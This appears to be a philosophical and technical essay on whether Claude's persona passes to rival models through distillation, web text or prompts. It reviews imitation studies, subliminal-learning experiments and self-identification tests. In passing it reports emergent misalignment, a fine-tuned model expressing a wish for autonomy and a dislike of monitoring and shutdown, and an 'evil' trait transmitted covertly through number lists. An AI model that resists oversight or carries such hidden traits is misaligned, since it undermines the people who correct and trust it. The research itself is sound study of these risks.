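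In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of a particular conversation. On his account, even two chats with Claude involve two different entities.

These proposals conflict with the pattern view only if a persona is assumed to be an individual. Loi describes a study in which Douglas and colleagues (2026) distinguished six boundaries an AI might draw around itself: its weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or the larger system around the model. They tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Loi notes that adopting a boundary doesn't make it the true one. Deciding whether a persona has spread between developers requires only the character boundary, and two different individuals can share a character.

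### Lucky and roundabout histories

On Parfit's widest version, even an absurd causal history counts. Suppose a damaged file garbles Claude's answers on their way into a recipient's training data, and by a fluke the garbled text produces exactly Claude's character. The persona has survived on this version because Claude's answers are among the causes, although the case looks as deviant as that of the gunman and the startled pigs. Yoshizawa and Kanai go further than Parfit, whose widest version still requires some cause. If two developers who had never heard of each other produced equivalent agents, their criterion would give both agents the same self, though it would be odd to say that either developer had carried anything to the other.

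A defender can accept that nothing passed between those developers and still say that both models have the same character. Whether the character travelled is a question about the past, and the second model, like Parfit's cured patient, is no worse for having an unlikely history. The defender can also point out that chance rarely produces a whole pattern. A model might happen to match Claude on twenty answers, but a character also includes what the model would do in untested situations. Yoshizawa and Kanai add that the contents of a character have to guide conduct. An agent that describes itself as fond of chocolate but never chooses any does not have that trait.

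This reply is a good one for anyone who cares only about what the recipient is like. It is less useful to a company that wants to know whether a rival took something from it, or to an engineer tracing a fault to its source. It also concerns individual outcomes, whereas the claim that distillation carries personas is about what usually happens. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how often it works, even if a patient it has cured does not. Anyone who holds the widest version therefore still has a reason to ask which routes are reliable.

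### The claim that only a name and a manner pass

The opposite view goes back to a 2023 experiment. Several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested these reports by building their own imitations. They trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They assembled this broad dataset without querying ChatGPT, using material people had already posted online. It contained about 50,000 shared dialogues, 27,000 answers from a public comparison of humans with ChatGPT, and 10,000 exchanges with bots on Discord.

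The imitations impressed people at first. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues then measured how similar the imitation's style was to ChatGPT's. As a ceiling, they compared two sets of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompts.

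| Likeness to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

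On most of these measures, the imitation's answers were nearly as close to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's were to each other, but its knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before training on the broad dataset and 15 afterwards, against 31 for ChatGPT. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the imitation gave a tidy overview, a list and a closing summary, like ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers of the same type as the test raised the score to 27, so the model could learn specific content from data that concentrated on it.

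Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on what it already knows. Applied to personas, this would mean that a recipient learns to sound like another assistant but keeps the values its own training gave it. That claim goes beyond the study, which measured knowledge, coding and problem-solving but for the most part did not measure values. The researchers also use the word "persona" for the style that does transfer, and they expected that a group with an equally good base model could easily mimic another's persona and behaviour.

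Later research on played roles gives the claim better support. Beckmann and Butlin report that when Sturgeon and colleagues used prompts, examples or ordinary character training to have models play historical figures, the models did so convincingly, but their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. They also cite Berczi and Kim's finding that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which Voldemort has been induced more deeply does not. A recipient model could likewise speak as Claude, in Claude's style, while a different character determined what it would agree to do.

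Other changes since 2023 weaken the claim. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting about 40 times as many exchanges from Claude as there were examples in the 2023 dataset, although some of those examples had several turns. Today's recipient models also start from much stronger base models than LLaMA, and Gudibande and colleagues blamed weak base models for most of the shortfall. They trained only on ChatGPT's finished answers, and noted that using the source model to guide reinforcement learning might work better.

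A small amount of data can change a model's values. In emergent misalignment research, models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations. Chua and colleagues trained a model on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious, and it also began to express a desire for autonomy and a dislike of monitoring and shutdown.

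Beckmann and Butlin explain such shifts through directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to characters. Some forms of fine-tuning can simply add a fixed vector *b* to that activity at every step. If *v* is the direction for a character the model already has, and training produces

*b* = *αv*

then training has turned that character up by the amount *α*. Insecure code can't have taught the model malicious views about medicine or dinner invitations, so these must have been in the weights already. None of these experiments copied one company's assistant into another's model, but they undermine the assumption that a small dataset can change only the surface.

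### Where manner ends and values begin

The 2023 study contains evidence that manner and values overlap. As Gudibande and colleagues added ChatGPT data, their imitation models produced less toxic text, because they had learned to refuse requests the way ChatGPT did. A refusal has a characteristic wording, which is manner, but it also withholds something from the user, which is conduct. Copying ChatGPT's authoritative tone also made the models less trustworthy. ChatGPT's confident answers were often correct, but an imitation that adopted the confidence without the knowledge became more misleading, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

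Loi's "load-bearing" example raises the same problem. The habit of pointing out what a user's argument depends on is partly style and partly a judgment about what matters in the conversation. Anyone who calls the habit style concedes that much of Claude's character can pass to another developer's model. If they call it a value instead, they would have to explain why it couldn't pass to that model along with the phrase.

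The best reply is that these habits may be shallow. A model can learn to refuse certain requests with an apology, and then help when the same request comes in an unfamiliar form. Loi warns of a similar error in interpretability research, where a direction might control warmth and favourite phrases but have no effect once the model has to disagree with someone or explain something technical. On this reply, we see a model's values in how it behaves in situations far from its training examples, and we can't tell from Gudibande and colleagues' toxicity test what their models would have done there.

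The reply works for the toxicity result, but emergent misalignment is harder to set aside because it does extend to unrelated situations. A defender of the claim would have to say that the malicious values came from characters the recipient model had already learned, so no values passed to it from elsewhere. That answer is coherent, but it makes the claim depend on where the values came from, when the claim was supposed to hold whatever the route.

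### What would count against each view

The pattern view is partly a definition, which no experiment can refute, but Yoshizawa and Kanai add a testable prediction to their version. They consider two agents. One receives a copy of the memories and commitments that an agent built up through its own interactions. The other never had those interactions and receives the same contents in a third party's wording. They predict that both will show the same pattern of self-related behaviour, and they accept that systematic differences would count against their claim that the four components capture what matters.

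To run a version of this experiment on personas, researchers would train one copy of a base model on Claude's answers and another on dialogues that writers had composed from a detailed description of Claude. Once the two copies matched on a broad set of tests, researchers would try them in new situations and under pressure. If the copies then behaved differently, someone who holds that the pattern matters and the route does not could fairly say that the first tests had missed part of the pattern. But if every fuller set of tests revealed another difference traceable to how the copies were trained, that reply would begin to look unconvincing.

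The pattern view would also have nothing to be about if Claude had no deeper character. Loi accepts that controlled tests might show Claude's recognisable character to be just a stereotype, with people no longer recognising its answers once the name and catchphrases were removed. A direct search for the character inside Claude would need Anthropic's cooperation, because outsiders can't see its internal activity. Researchers can make an open model write like Claude and study that, but they would be learning how the imitation works.

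The claim that only a name and a manner pass between models is easier to refute. Researchers could pick a value on which assistants differ, such as political stance, which one experiment has already tested in Qwen. Honesty would be a poor choice because Claude and GPT-5.2 differed little on it. The researchers would remove names, stock phrases and everything about politics from several assistants' answers, then train a separate copy of one base model on each set. If each copy moved towards its source's politics, something beyond name and manner would have passed. They could also examine the copies' internal activity, where Gilg and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, found a direction that tracks how much the active persona likes a task. A copy that had changed only its wording should show little movement along that direction.

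One clear success would refute the claim that nothing else ever passes, but it wouldn't show that a whole persona had passed. Repeated failures with capable recipient models and millions of examples would be strong evidence for the claim.

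## Two views on which the route decides

The pattern view treats all three routes alike, and so does the claim that only a name and a manner pass. On two other views, whether a recipient has a source's persona depends on how it came to resemble that source. On the copying view, it has the persona only if it got the persona's features from the source. On the normal-production view, it has the persona only if the process that ordinarily produces such a persona also produced this one.

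### Copying a character and setting one off

The copying view borrows from a dispute about culture. In 1976, Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, stories and habits spread as genes do, by getting copied, and he called these units memes. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, replied that two cultural items can be very similar, with a chain of causes running from one to the other, and still not be original and copy. The blog post *Daniel Dennett* (2013), whose author defends memes, quotes the test Sperber used. B is a copy of A only if

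1. A causes B, together with background conditions;
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects; and
3. the process that produces B gets the information behind the resemblance from A.

The third condition matters most. Aunger explains in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the book that contains Sperber's paper, that Sperber meant this condition to exclude cases where the recipient reconstructs the information for itself.

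Contagious laughter is such a case. One person's laugh causes another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe the first laugh as a trigger and not a model. They think addictions spread in both ways at once. A smoker might show a friend how to inhale, for instance, and so trigger a susceptibility that the friend already had.

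Claude's answers could likewise teach a recipient model a new character or only bring out one it had already learned during pre-training. The persona selection model is compatible with both possibilities.

The third condition doesn't require direct contact with the source. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, describe information as something an object has because of what caused it. Tree rings contain information about a tree's age because the seasons caused them, and a picture of Madonna on a screen contains information about her face although it reached the screen by a complicated path. In the same way, if a model builds a character from Claude's published conversations, that character contains information about Claude. If training on Claude's answers later brings the character out, the training has triggered it, but some of the copying had already happened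 through the web. So we have to ask what each route supplied, as well as where the finished character came from.

If Claude's answers only trigger a character in the recipient, we also need to explain why they trigger one like Claude instead of a pirate. *Not rational, but not brutely causal either* (Antony 2020) discusses a similar problem for Jerry Fodor, who held that people don't acquire concepts by any rational process and that experience simply causes them to have the concepts. If so, it is puzzling that people usually get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs, since a brute cause could in principle be anything. The persona selection model's explanation in Claude's case is that the recipient has learned what kinds of character write such answers. But then the answers do give the recipient information about which of its characters to present.

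### How much information a choice contains

Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose pre-training has left a recipient with four complete characters, and training on Claude's answers settles which of them it presents. A signal that picks one of four alternatives conveys at most

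log₂(4) = 2 bits

The character that then appears may have a sense of humour, political opinions and many other traits, but the signal conveyed no more than 2 bits, and the recipient already had the rest of the information.

Suppose that the recipient has to learn a new character with 100 independent traits, each equally likely to be present or absent. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such characters, so specifying one takes 100 bits. If each trait came in eight equally likely degrees, it would take 300 bits. The traits of real characters tend to go together, which reduces the number of bits needed, but it would still be far more than 2.

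We can't tell which of these happened from the size of the training set. The millions of exchanges that Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting could have taught a model a great deal about programming while only changing which of its existing characters it plays.

The number of bits also depends on the probability the recipient already assigns to the character. Picking out a character with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. For a Claude-like character with a probability of 1%, that is about 6.6 bits. If the recipient has no information about Claude and assigns equal probability to all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of traits, picking out Claude's exact combination again takes 100 bits.

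This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between triggering a character and copying one. The more details the source has to settle, the more credit it deserves for the result, even if the recipient could already have played every possible character. In the second example, one could say that the recipient already contained all 2¹⁰⁰ characters, because it could have played any of them, and that training only selected one. But a printer's tray of metal type contains the letters of every novel in the same sense, and we still credit the manuscript for what the book says.

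In *Replicate After Reading*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2018) defends the idea that culture replicates, while distinguishing between extracting information from what someone sees or hears and evoking information they already have. He applies this distinction at different levels of resolution. For example, a recipient model might extract from Claude's answers that it should be a cautious assistant, then use information it already had about what a cautious assistant would tell someone who asks about sleeping pills. The model would get its caution from Claude, but not the particular advice it gives.

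Bits measure how much came from the source, which can be a poor guide to importance. A recipient might take in thousands of bits about Claude's punctuation and favourite words and none about when to tell the truth. Or it might have two ready-made characters that differ only in whether they deceive people, in which case a single bit from Claude would settle the most important thing about it. Sperber's second condition is supposed to deal with this by requiring resemblance in the relevant respects, but *Daniel Dennett* criticises Sperber's conditions for not specifying which respects those are. Anyone who applies them to personas has to decide how much weight to give the name, the manner, the values and the self-picture.

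### Whether pure copying asks too much

Claidière and colleagues give a simple example of learning that isn't pure copying. A lecturer misspells a word on the board, and a student taking notes writes it correctly. The student has learned from the lecturer but supplied the spelling herself. Similarly, a child learning the word "dog" can imitate its sound but can't observe its meaning. She has to work out from a few examples that the word covers all dogs, rather than only terriers or every four-legged animal.

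According to Claidière and colleagues, human learning both preserves and reconstructs what is learned, except in rare cases such as learning by rote. *The Trouble with Memes* likewise calls faithful transmission the exception in culture. Scott-Phillips reports that the two main schools of research on cultural evolution accept this and disagree only about how much it matters. The balance between preservation and reconstruction varies with the material. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) cites experiments, including some on urban legends, that found both faithful transmission and systematic change. It also describes a common kind of loss, in which someone hears a message with parts ABCDEF and keeps only ADE.

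If carrying a persona required pure copying, hardly any persona would count as carried, and by the same standard hardly anyone would have got their native language from their parents. Sperber could accept that result because he wanted to show that culture mostly doesn't replicate. The result is less useful for telling one recipient model from another.

A looser standard would require only that the source served as the template, even if no copy is exact. Gil-White (2005) calls exact replication a red herring in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, and imagines a tennis player named Bob with an admired serve. Everyone who tries to copy it gets it slightly wrong, but if their errors are small and don't lean in any one direction, the average of their attempts is still Bob's serve. A single recipient's differences from Claude are therefore weak evidence against copying. Training many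 recipients and seeing where they cluster would be more informative.

The errors may also lean in a particular direction. Claidière and colleagues call the types on which learners tend to converge attractors, and illustrate them with two pronunciations of "data", the Latin-sounding "dar-ta" and the more English "day-ta". Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of times people use each at one step. In their simplified model, the numbers at the next step are

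*a*′ = 5*a* + 0.1*b*
*b*′ = 4*a* + 5*b*

The two pronunciations are equally good at producing more of themselves, which is why 5 appears twice. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta" instead, because it fits the sounds of English better, and the reverse is rare. Even if "day-ta" starts at 0.1% of uses, it ends up at 86%. A listener who says "day-ta" may well have learned the word from someone who says "dar-ta".

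Assistants may have attractors too. If post-training on almost any company's answers pushes a model towards the same polite and helpful character, a recipient will resemble Claude in those respects whether it was trained on Claude's answers or ChatGPT's. Two companies could also produce similar characters separately, by training on much of the same web text and rewarding the same sort of answer. Aunger lists separate learning in similar surroundings as one of the standard alternatives to transmission for explaining why two people share a belief.

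Biologists have a measure that separates the source's contribution from such a shared pull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) describes heritability as the slope of a line that relates the average trait of the offspring to the trait of the parents. Perfect replication is the special case in which, without any variation in the environment, the slope is exactly 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one source's answers average 300 words and another's average 100, and that recipients built from one base model end up averaging 240 and 140. The slope is

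(240 − 140) / (300 − 100) = 0.5

The recipients' answers differed in length by half as much as the sources' did. Both recipients were pulled towards 180 words, the one length at which source and recipient would match. If both had produced answers of 180 words, the slope would be zero, and the choice of source would have had no effect on answer length.

Each trait needs its own slope. Charbonneau (2019), in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, finds that researchers on culture have no agreed definition of faithful transmission and no common scale for it. They often write as if a way of learning were equally faithful whatever people were learning, and Charbonneau argues against this assumption. A claim that distillation copies 50% of a persona would have the same defect, which can be avoided by naming the trait, the sources and the base model, as in a claim that distillation transmits half of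 the difference in answer length between these sources to this base model.

A slope also can't distinguish copying from triggering when there are only two sources, since the recipient might already have a wordy character and a terse one. With 20 sources that differed by small steps, a recipient switching between a few ready-made characters should jump from one length to another, while one that copied should change gradually. But a gradual change wouldn't prove copying, because a model might also produce it by blending two of its characters.

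Oddities are better evidence. If the student had repeated the lecturer's spelling mistake, we would know where she got it, because she had no reason to make it on her own. Claidière and colleagues make a similar point about colours. People's eyes lead them to much the same idea of red whatever examples they learned from, but the meaning of "crimson" varies much more between people and between languages. A model's honesty is more like red, and a habit of answering "petrichor" is more like crimson. This is a problem for the copying view, because the traits that are easiest to trace to a source are often the least important.

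### Only the normal way of making a persona

The normal-production view is stricter about history. It resembles Parfit's narrow version, on which survival must have its normal cause. A closer parallel, from biology, is a proposal by Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They hold that one thing is a copy of another only if it comes from a process whose biological function is to make such copies, so resemblance with just any causal connection isn't enough. A young bird's song can count as a copy of an older bird's because the function of that kind of learning is to pass on the song.

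For an assistant, the normal process might be the developer's own character training. Anthropic decides what Claude should be like and trains its models accordingly, so on this reading Claude's persona exists wherever that training has produced it. A successor model qualifies even though its weights are new, and so does a copy of a model whose weights the developer has published. If a law firm downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and fine-tunes it on contracts, Alibaba's training still produced whatever part of the character the fine-tuning doesn't change. But a rival's distilled model never qualifies, however closely its character matches the original, because the rival did the training.

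In-house distillation is a problem for this reading. A small Claude trained on a larger Claude's answers clearly seems to have Claude's persona, and a rival that trains a model on Claude's answers is using much the same method. If the persona carries over in the first case but not the second, the only difference seems to be who ran the training.

A defender could reply that the two processes have different purposes. A company that shrinks its own assistant normally wants the small version to be the same assistant, so keeping the character is part of the purpose. For the companies that Anthropic accuses, any character that carried over was a by-product. This difference is real and fits the proposal from biology, but it doesn't separate Anthropic from its rivals in general. If a rival distilled Claude in order to preserve its character, the process would have the right purpose, so by this test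 the rival's model would have the persona.

The other candidate for the normal process is descent from the same weights. Dawkins counts all the replicas of a particular piece of DNA as one gene, so genes form family trees, and a piece of DNA with the same sequence but a separate origin belongs to a different tree. Weights form family trees too, because a downloaded file of weights is an exact copy of the original and each fine-tuned version descends from the file its makers started with.

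On this reading, the law firm's model clearly has Qwen's persona. The copying view gives the same result, since Aunger observes that photocopies and downloads satisfy all of Sperber's conditions. But on this reading of descent, a rival's distilled model doesn't have the source's persona if the rival started from a different base model. Starting from the same open base model wouldn't be enough either, because that model existed before either persona did. The recipient would have to descend from weights that already had the source's persona. A shared base may still matter in practice, because in experiments on "subliminal learning", traits passed through seemingly unrelated data mainly between models that had started from the same weights.

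This reading has an implication for successor models that few people would accept. The line of descent is unbroken when Anthropic continues training from an existing Claude model, but it ends if Anthropic trains a new base model from scratch. The new Claude would then have no better claim to the old one's persona than Kimi has.

Descent from the same weights isn't sufficient either. Someone could fine-tune a friendly open model until it was cruel in every conversation. The cruel model would descend from the friendly one, but we wouldn't say it had kept the persona. The view therefore has to add that the character must stay similar, and similarity then largely settles a question that history was supposed to settle.

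### Whether such a young technology has a normal way

An obvious objection to both readings is that there is no normal way to train a chat assistant yet. Companies have been training them for only a few years and keep changing how they do it. Human eyes, by contrast, have worked the same way for as long as there have been people, so it is clear how an artificial eye differs from a normal one.

The complaint would be decisive if "normal" just meant "usual". If, in a few years, most new assistants came from distilling other companies' assistants, distillation would become usual, and Kimi K2.5 would come to have Claude's persona without either model changing.

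A defender can say that "normal" refers to what a process is for, and that even a new process can have a purpose. The first photocopier was for making copies from its first day. This answers the complaint about age, but it again raises the problem of the rival who distils Claude to preserve its character.

Descent doesn't depend on custom either, and tracking it is useful in practice. If an open model has a hidden fault in its weights, its fine-tuned copies may well share it, and this was as true of the first open models as it is of the latest. The successor trained from scratch is still the difficulty.

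A looser idea of descent would include the successor. Claidière and colleagues describe a way of thinking, which they trace to Darwin, that treats types as historical populations whose features may change, rather than defining them by an essence. By analogy, Claude could be a family of characters, each shaped by some of the same people, documents and data as the one before. Anthropic's next model would belong to the family whatever weights it started from. But a Kimi model trained on millions of Claude's answers would also descend from Claude in this sense, on a side branch, much as French and Romanian both descend from Latin.

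So the strict idea of descent excludes some of Claude's own successors, and the loose one includes its rivals' models. To include every successor and exclude every rival, a defender has to appeal to the company's authority and say that the models with Claude's persona are the ones Anthropic makes and calls Claude. That rule is sensible for trademarks and for deciding who is responsible when an assistant does harm, but it is a poor account of a character. If Anthropic sold the weights to another company, which kept training new versions in the same way, the rule would imply that those versions lacked the persona because the owner had changed.

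The copying view is stronger. It has no sharp boundary, and someone has to decide which traits are relevant, but researchers can find out how much of each trait came from the source. The table shows what each of the four views implies for the three routes.

| View | Training on the source's answers | Learning about the source from the web | A prompt to be the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern is enough | Carries the persona if the recipient ends up with the whole pattern | Carries it on the same condition | Carries it on the same condition, while the prompt stays in the context |
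| Only a name and a manner pass | The recipient sounds like the source but keeps its own values | Same result | Same result, until the conversation ends |
| The features must come from the source | Carries the traits that the recipient learned from the answers, and sets off any that it already had | Carries traits that the source's own text or accurate reports supplied, but not those that people invented or the model filled in | A bare name supplies a few bits and calls up a stored character; a detailed description can carry the traits it spells out |
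| Only normal production counts | Doesn't carry the persona to a rival if the developer's own training is required; if descent is required, carries nothing by itself | Doesn't carry it | Doesn't carry it; a prompted copy of the source's own weights would have the persona already |

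## Training on another assistant's answers: does it copy the character or set it off?

Experimenters can test whether another assistant's answers taught a character to the model trained on them or brought out one it already had. They do this by changing which assistant the answers come from and by removing information from the answers. The results differ between layers of the persona.

### What distillation rewards

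A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it uses those probabilities to pick one. A developer can train a recipient on the source's full probabilities or only on the tokens the software picked.

Let *p* be the source's probabilities, *q* the recipient's, and *c*ₜ the prompt plus the answer up to position *t*. The classic method adjusts the recipient's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far *q* is from *p*:

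full loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *c*ₜ) log [*p*(*v* | *c*ₜ) / *q*(*v* | *c*ₜ)]

Here *v* runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The other method uses just the token *y*ₜ that the source produced at each position:

text loss = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

Averaged over every answer the source might write, the loss for training on its text and the loss for training on its full probabilities differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the recipient. With unlimited answers, both would therefore train the recipient toward the same result. With a limited number, the recipient learns more per answer from the full probabilities. Suppose a source would name "lavender" as its favourite smell nine times in ten and "petrichor" once. The recipient could learn this from the probabilities after a single question, but would need many answers to the same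 question to learn it from the text alone.

Companies can read the full probabilities of their own models, and anyone can compute them for a model with published weights. Claude's customers receive only the text, so a rival distilling Claude has to use the text loss. Different companies' models also tend to split text into different tokens, which makes *p* and *q* hard to compare even when both are available.

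Neither formula includes a term for character. Training changes the weights in whatever way helps the recipient predict the source's next token, and adopting a character may be an easy way to do that.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A trait can pass from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025, and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure. The experimenters

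1. tell a model in a system prompt that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time;
2. have it continue lists of numbers, or do some other unrelated task;
3. throw away any output that refers to owls; and
4. train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the system prompt.

The copy often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal. A second copy, trained on numbers from a model that had no such prompt, is the control.

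The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 lists of numbers from a source told to love cats. The recipient named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time when it could change only a very small add-on to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

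Feng and colleagues found that the effect also appeared strongly with ordinary training, without LoRA, once the recipient had 500,000 different lists to learn from. Repeating a small set of lists worked poorly by comparison. Their finding contradicts *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA.

Another of Nief and colleagues' findings fits less well with the idea that a character has passed from one model to another. One recipient was trained with the same system prompt throughout, a line telling it that it was Qwen. It named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without any system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. We would normally expect a character trait to persist when the system prompt is removed.

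Traits more serious than a favourite animal can also transfer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a source a system prompt that made it evil and trained recipients on its lists of numbers. After 40,000 lists, language models acting as judges rated 33.7% of the recipient's answers to open questions unsafe, compared with 2% for the control. But the recipient's tendency to begin replies to harmful requests with a refusal hardly changed, so even here it took on only part of the source's conduct.

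Dong and colleagues also tried a method that uses more of the source's probabilities. The recipient writes the lists itself, the source scores each token, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence, from *q* to *p*. With 80,000 examples, this raised the preference for the target animal by 2.15 points on their scale, compared with 10.03 for training on finished text. Access to the source's probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee that more of its traits will transfer.

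### Why a shared starting point matters

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) cites an earlier proof that such a transfer is guaranteed if the two models start from the same weights and the source learns in small enough steps. A simplified version of the proof shows why the content of the data doesn't matter.

Suppose training gives the source its trait by moving the shared starting weights a small distance Δ. Its outputs on some unrelated inputs then shift by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. The recipient, still at the starting point, now takes a small step towards those shifted outputs. If the step has size *η* and training minimises the squared error, the recipient's weights move by

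*δ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

and the overlap between the two movements is

Δ · *δ* = *η* ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the recipient never moves against the source's direction, whether the inputs are questions or random numbers. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't show how far the recipient moves. Scientific American compares the process to pulling one string in a network, which drags the others along. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) likewise explains that the weights that continue a list of numbers also help answer questions about animals, so a change made for one task can affect the other.

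In the owl experiments, a system prompt gives the source model its preference without changing its weights, so the proof applies to them only by analogy. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) argue that the recipient learns a fixed direction in its internal activity that has roughly the same effect as the source's prompt.

The derivation fails if the recipient starts from different weights, because Δ is a direction among the source's weights and has no particular meaning among the recipient's. Blank and colleagues tested this by training Qwen on numbers from OLMo, the Allen Institute's model, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen, with sources that favored cats, dogs or tigers. In four of the six cases, the recipient named the source's favored animal less often than before training. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%. Feng and colleagues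 found only weak transfer between different base models.

Subliminal learning in this strict sense is therefore a poor explanation of how Claude's character could reach another developer's model. No rival starts from Claude's weights, so training a rival's model on Claude's lists of random numbers would probably not pass on any of Claude's character. The effect could matter when two companies build on the same open base model. Otherwise, a model can pick up another's character only from something recognisable in the text it is trained on.

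### A name that appeared in none of the answers

In July 2026, researchers tested whether ordinary answers contain enough of that recognisable quality. They took 1,000 everyday questions from a public dataset, leaving out its role-playing conversations, and collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The dataset's human-written answers served as a control. A text filter removed the roughly 1.2% of questions and answers that mentioned AI, a model or an AI company.

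The researchers trained a separate copy of each recipient on each set of answers. They then asked every copy 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, with no system prompt.

Before this training, the base model OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. Training on the human answers raised the GPT rate to 45.5%, partly because the model now named some assistant more often, while the Claude rate fell to 2.8%. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the GPT rate to 70.5%. Training on Sonnet 4's answers raised the Claude rate to 52.8%, and training on Sonnet 5's raised it to 54.0%. None of the training answers contained the name that the model later gave itself.

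The researchers think that OLMo had learned Claude's name and writing style during pre-training. Several of their other results support this. After training on GPT-4o's answers, eight of the nine base models they tested called themselves GPT significantly more often. The exception was Pythia, which was pre-trained on a collection of text from 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, so it had no such assistant to recognise.

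The recipients also tended to name the wrong version, mostly older and more famous members of the source's family, which people had written about more before the recipient's pre-training ended. For example, a large Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek had little effect on the name OLMo gave itself. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5's style has moved too far from the ChatGPT style found on the web. They say the newer Claude model was also generally less effective than the older one, but the OLMo results show no such drop, so this part of the explanation is less certain.

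To find out whether the style or the content of Sonnet 4's answers led models to call themselves Claude, the researchers had another model remove the formatting and rewrite the answers in "caveman" English, with sentences such as "Me talk place names by country". They then trained the three chat models that had responded most strongly to the original answers on the rewritten ones instead. Two of them almost stopped calling themselves Claude. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, still did so more often than before training, with a rise of 28 percentage points compared with 66 for the original answers, so the content must also have pointed to Claude in some way.

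Very little information is enough to change the name a model gives itself. The odds that OLMo would call itself Claude were almost 40 times higher after training on Sonnet 4's answers than after training on the human control. If we treat the training answers as evidence about which character is speaking, a 40-fold change requires a little over 5 bits (log₂ 40) in total across 1,000 answers. The change of name therefore doesn't show that OLMo learned anything else about Claude from those answers.

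Chat models gave less consistent results than base models. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS changed only in calling itself GPT more often. The researchers suspect that some developers had trained a firmer identity into their models.

After training on Claude's answers, the chat version of Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. To test whether it had also taken on Claude's values, the researchers asked it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. Sonnet 4 almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, but the Claude-tuned Qwen asserted it much more often. It described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Sonnet 4 hedged in all five.

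The experiment was small. The researchers trained each recipient only once on each set of answers, didn't tune the learning rate, and based every percentage on 22 questions. Small differences between sources could easily be noise. A rise from 2.8% to 52.8% is much harder to explain that way, although one training run isn't enough to tell how much the figure would vary between runs.

### Slight cues and familiar characters

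If Claude's style merely evokes a character the recipient model has already learned, training on a good imitation of Claude should work too. In an experiment that bears on this, Dong and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was Claude, had it produce narrowly restricted data on unrelated tasks, removed every name, and trained Google's Gemma on the result. With 100,000 examples, Gemma ranked Claude first among the identities it might have. Telling Qwen that it was GPT, Llama or Mistral had the corresponding effect. It isn't known how the data carried the identity. Preferences for animals and plants passed between these model families much less reliably.

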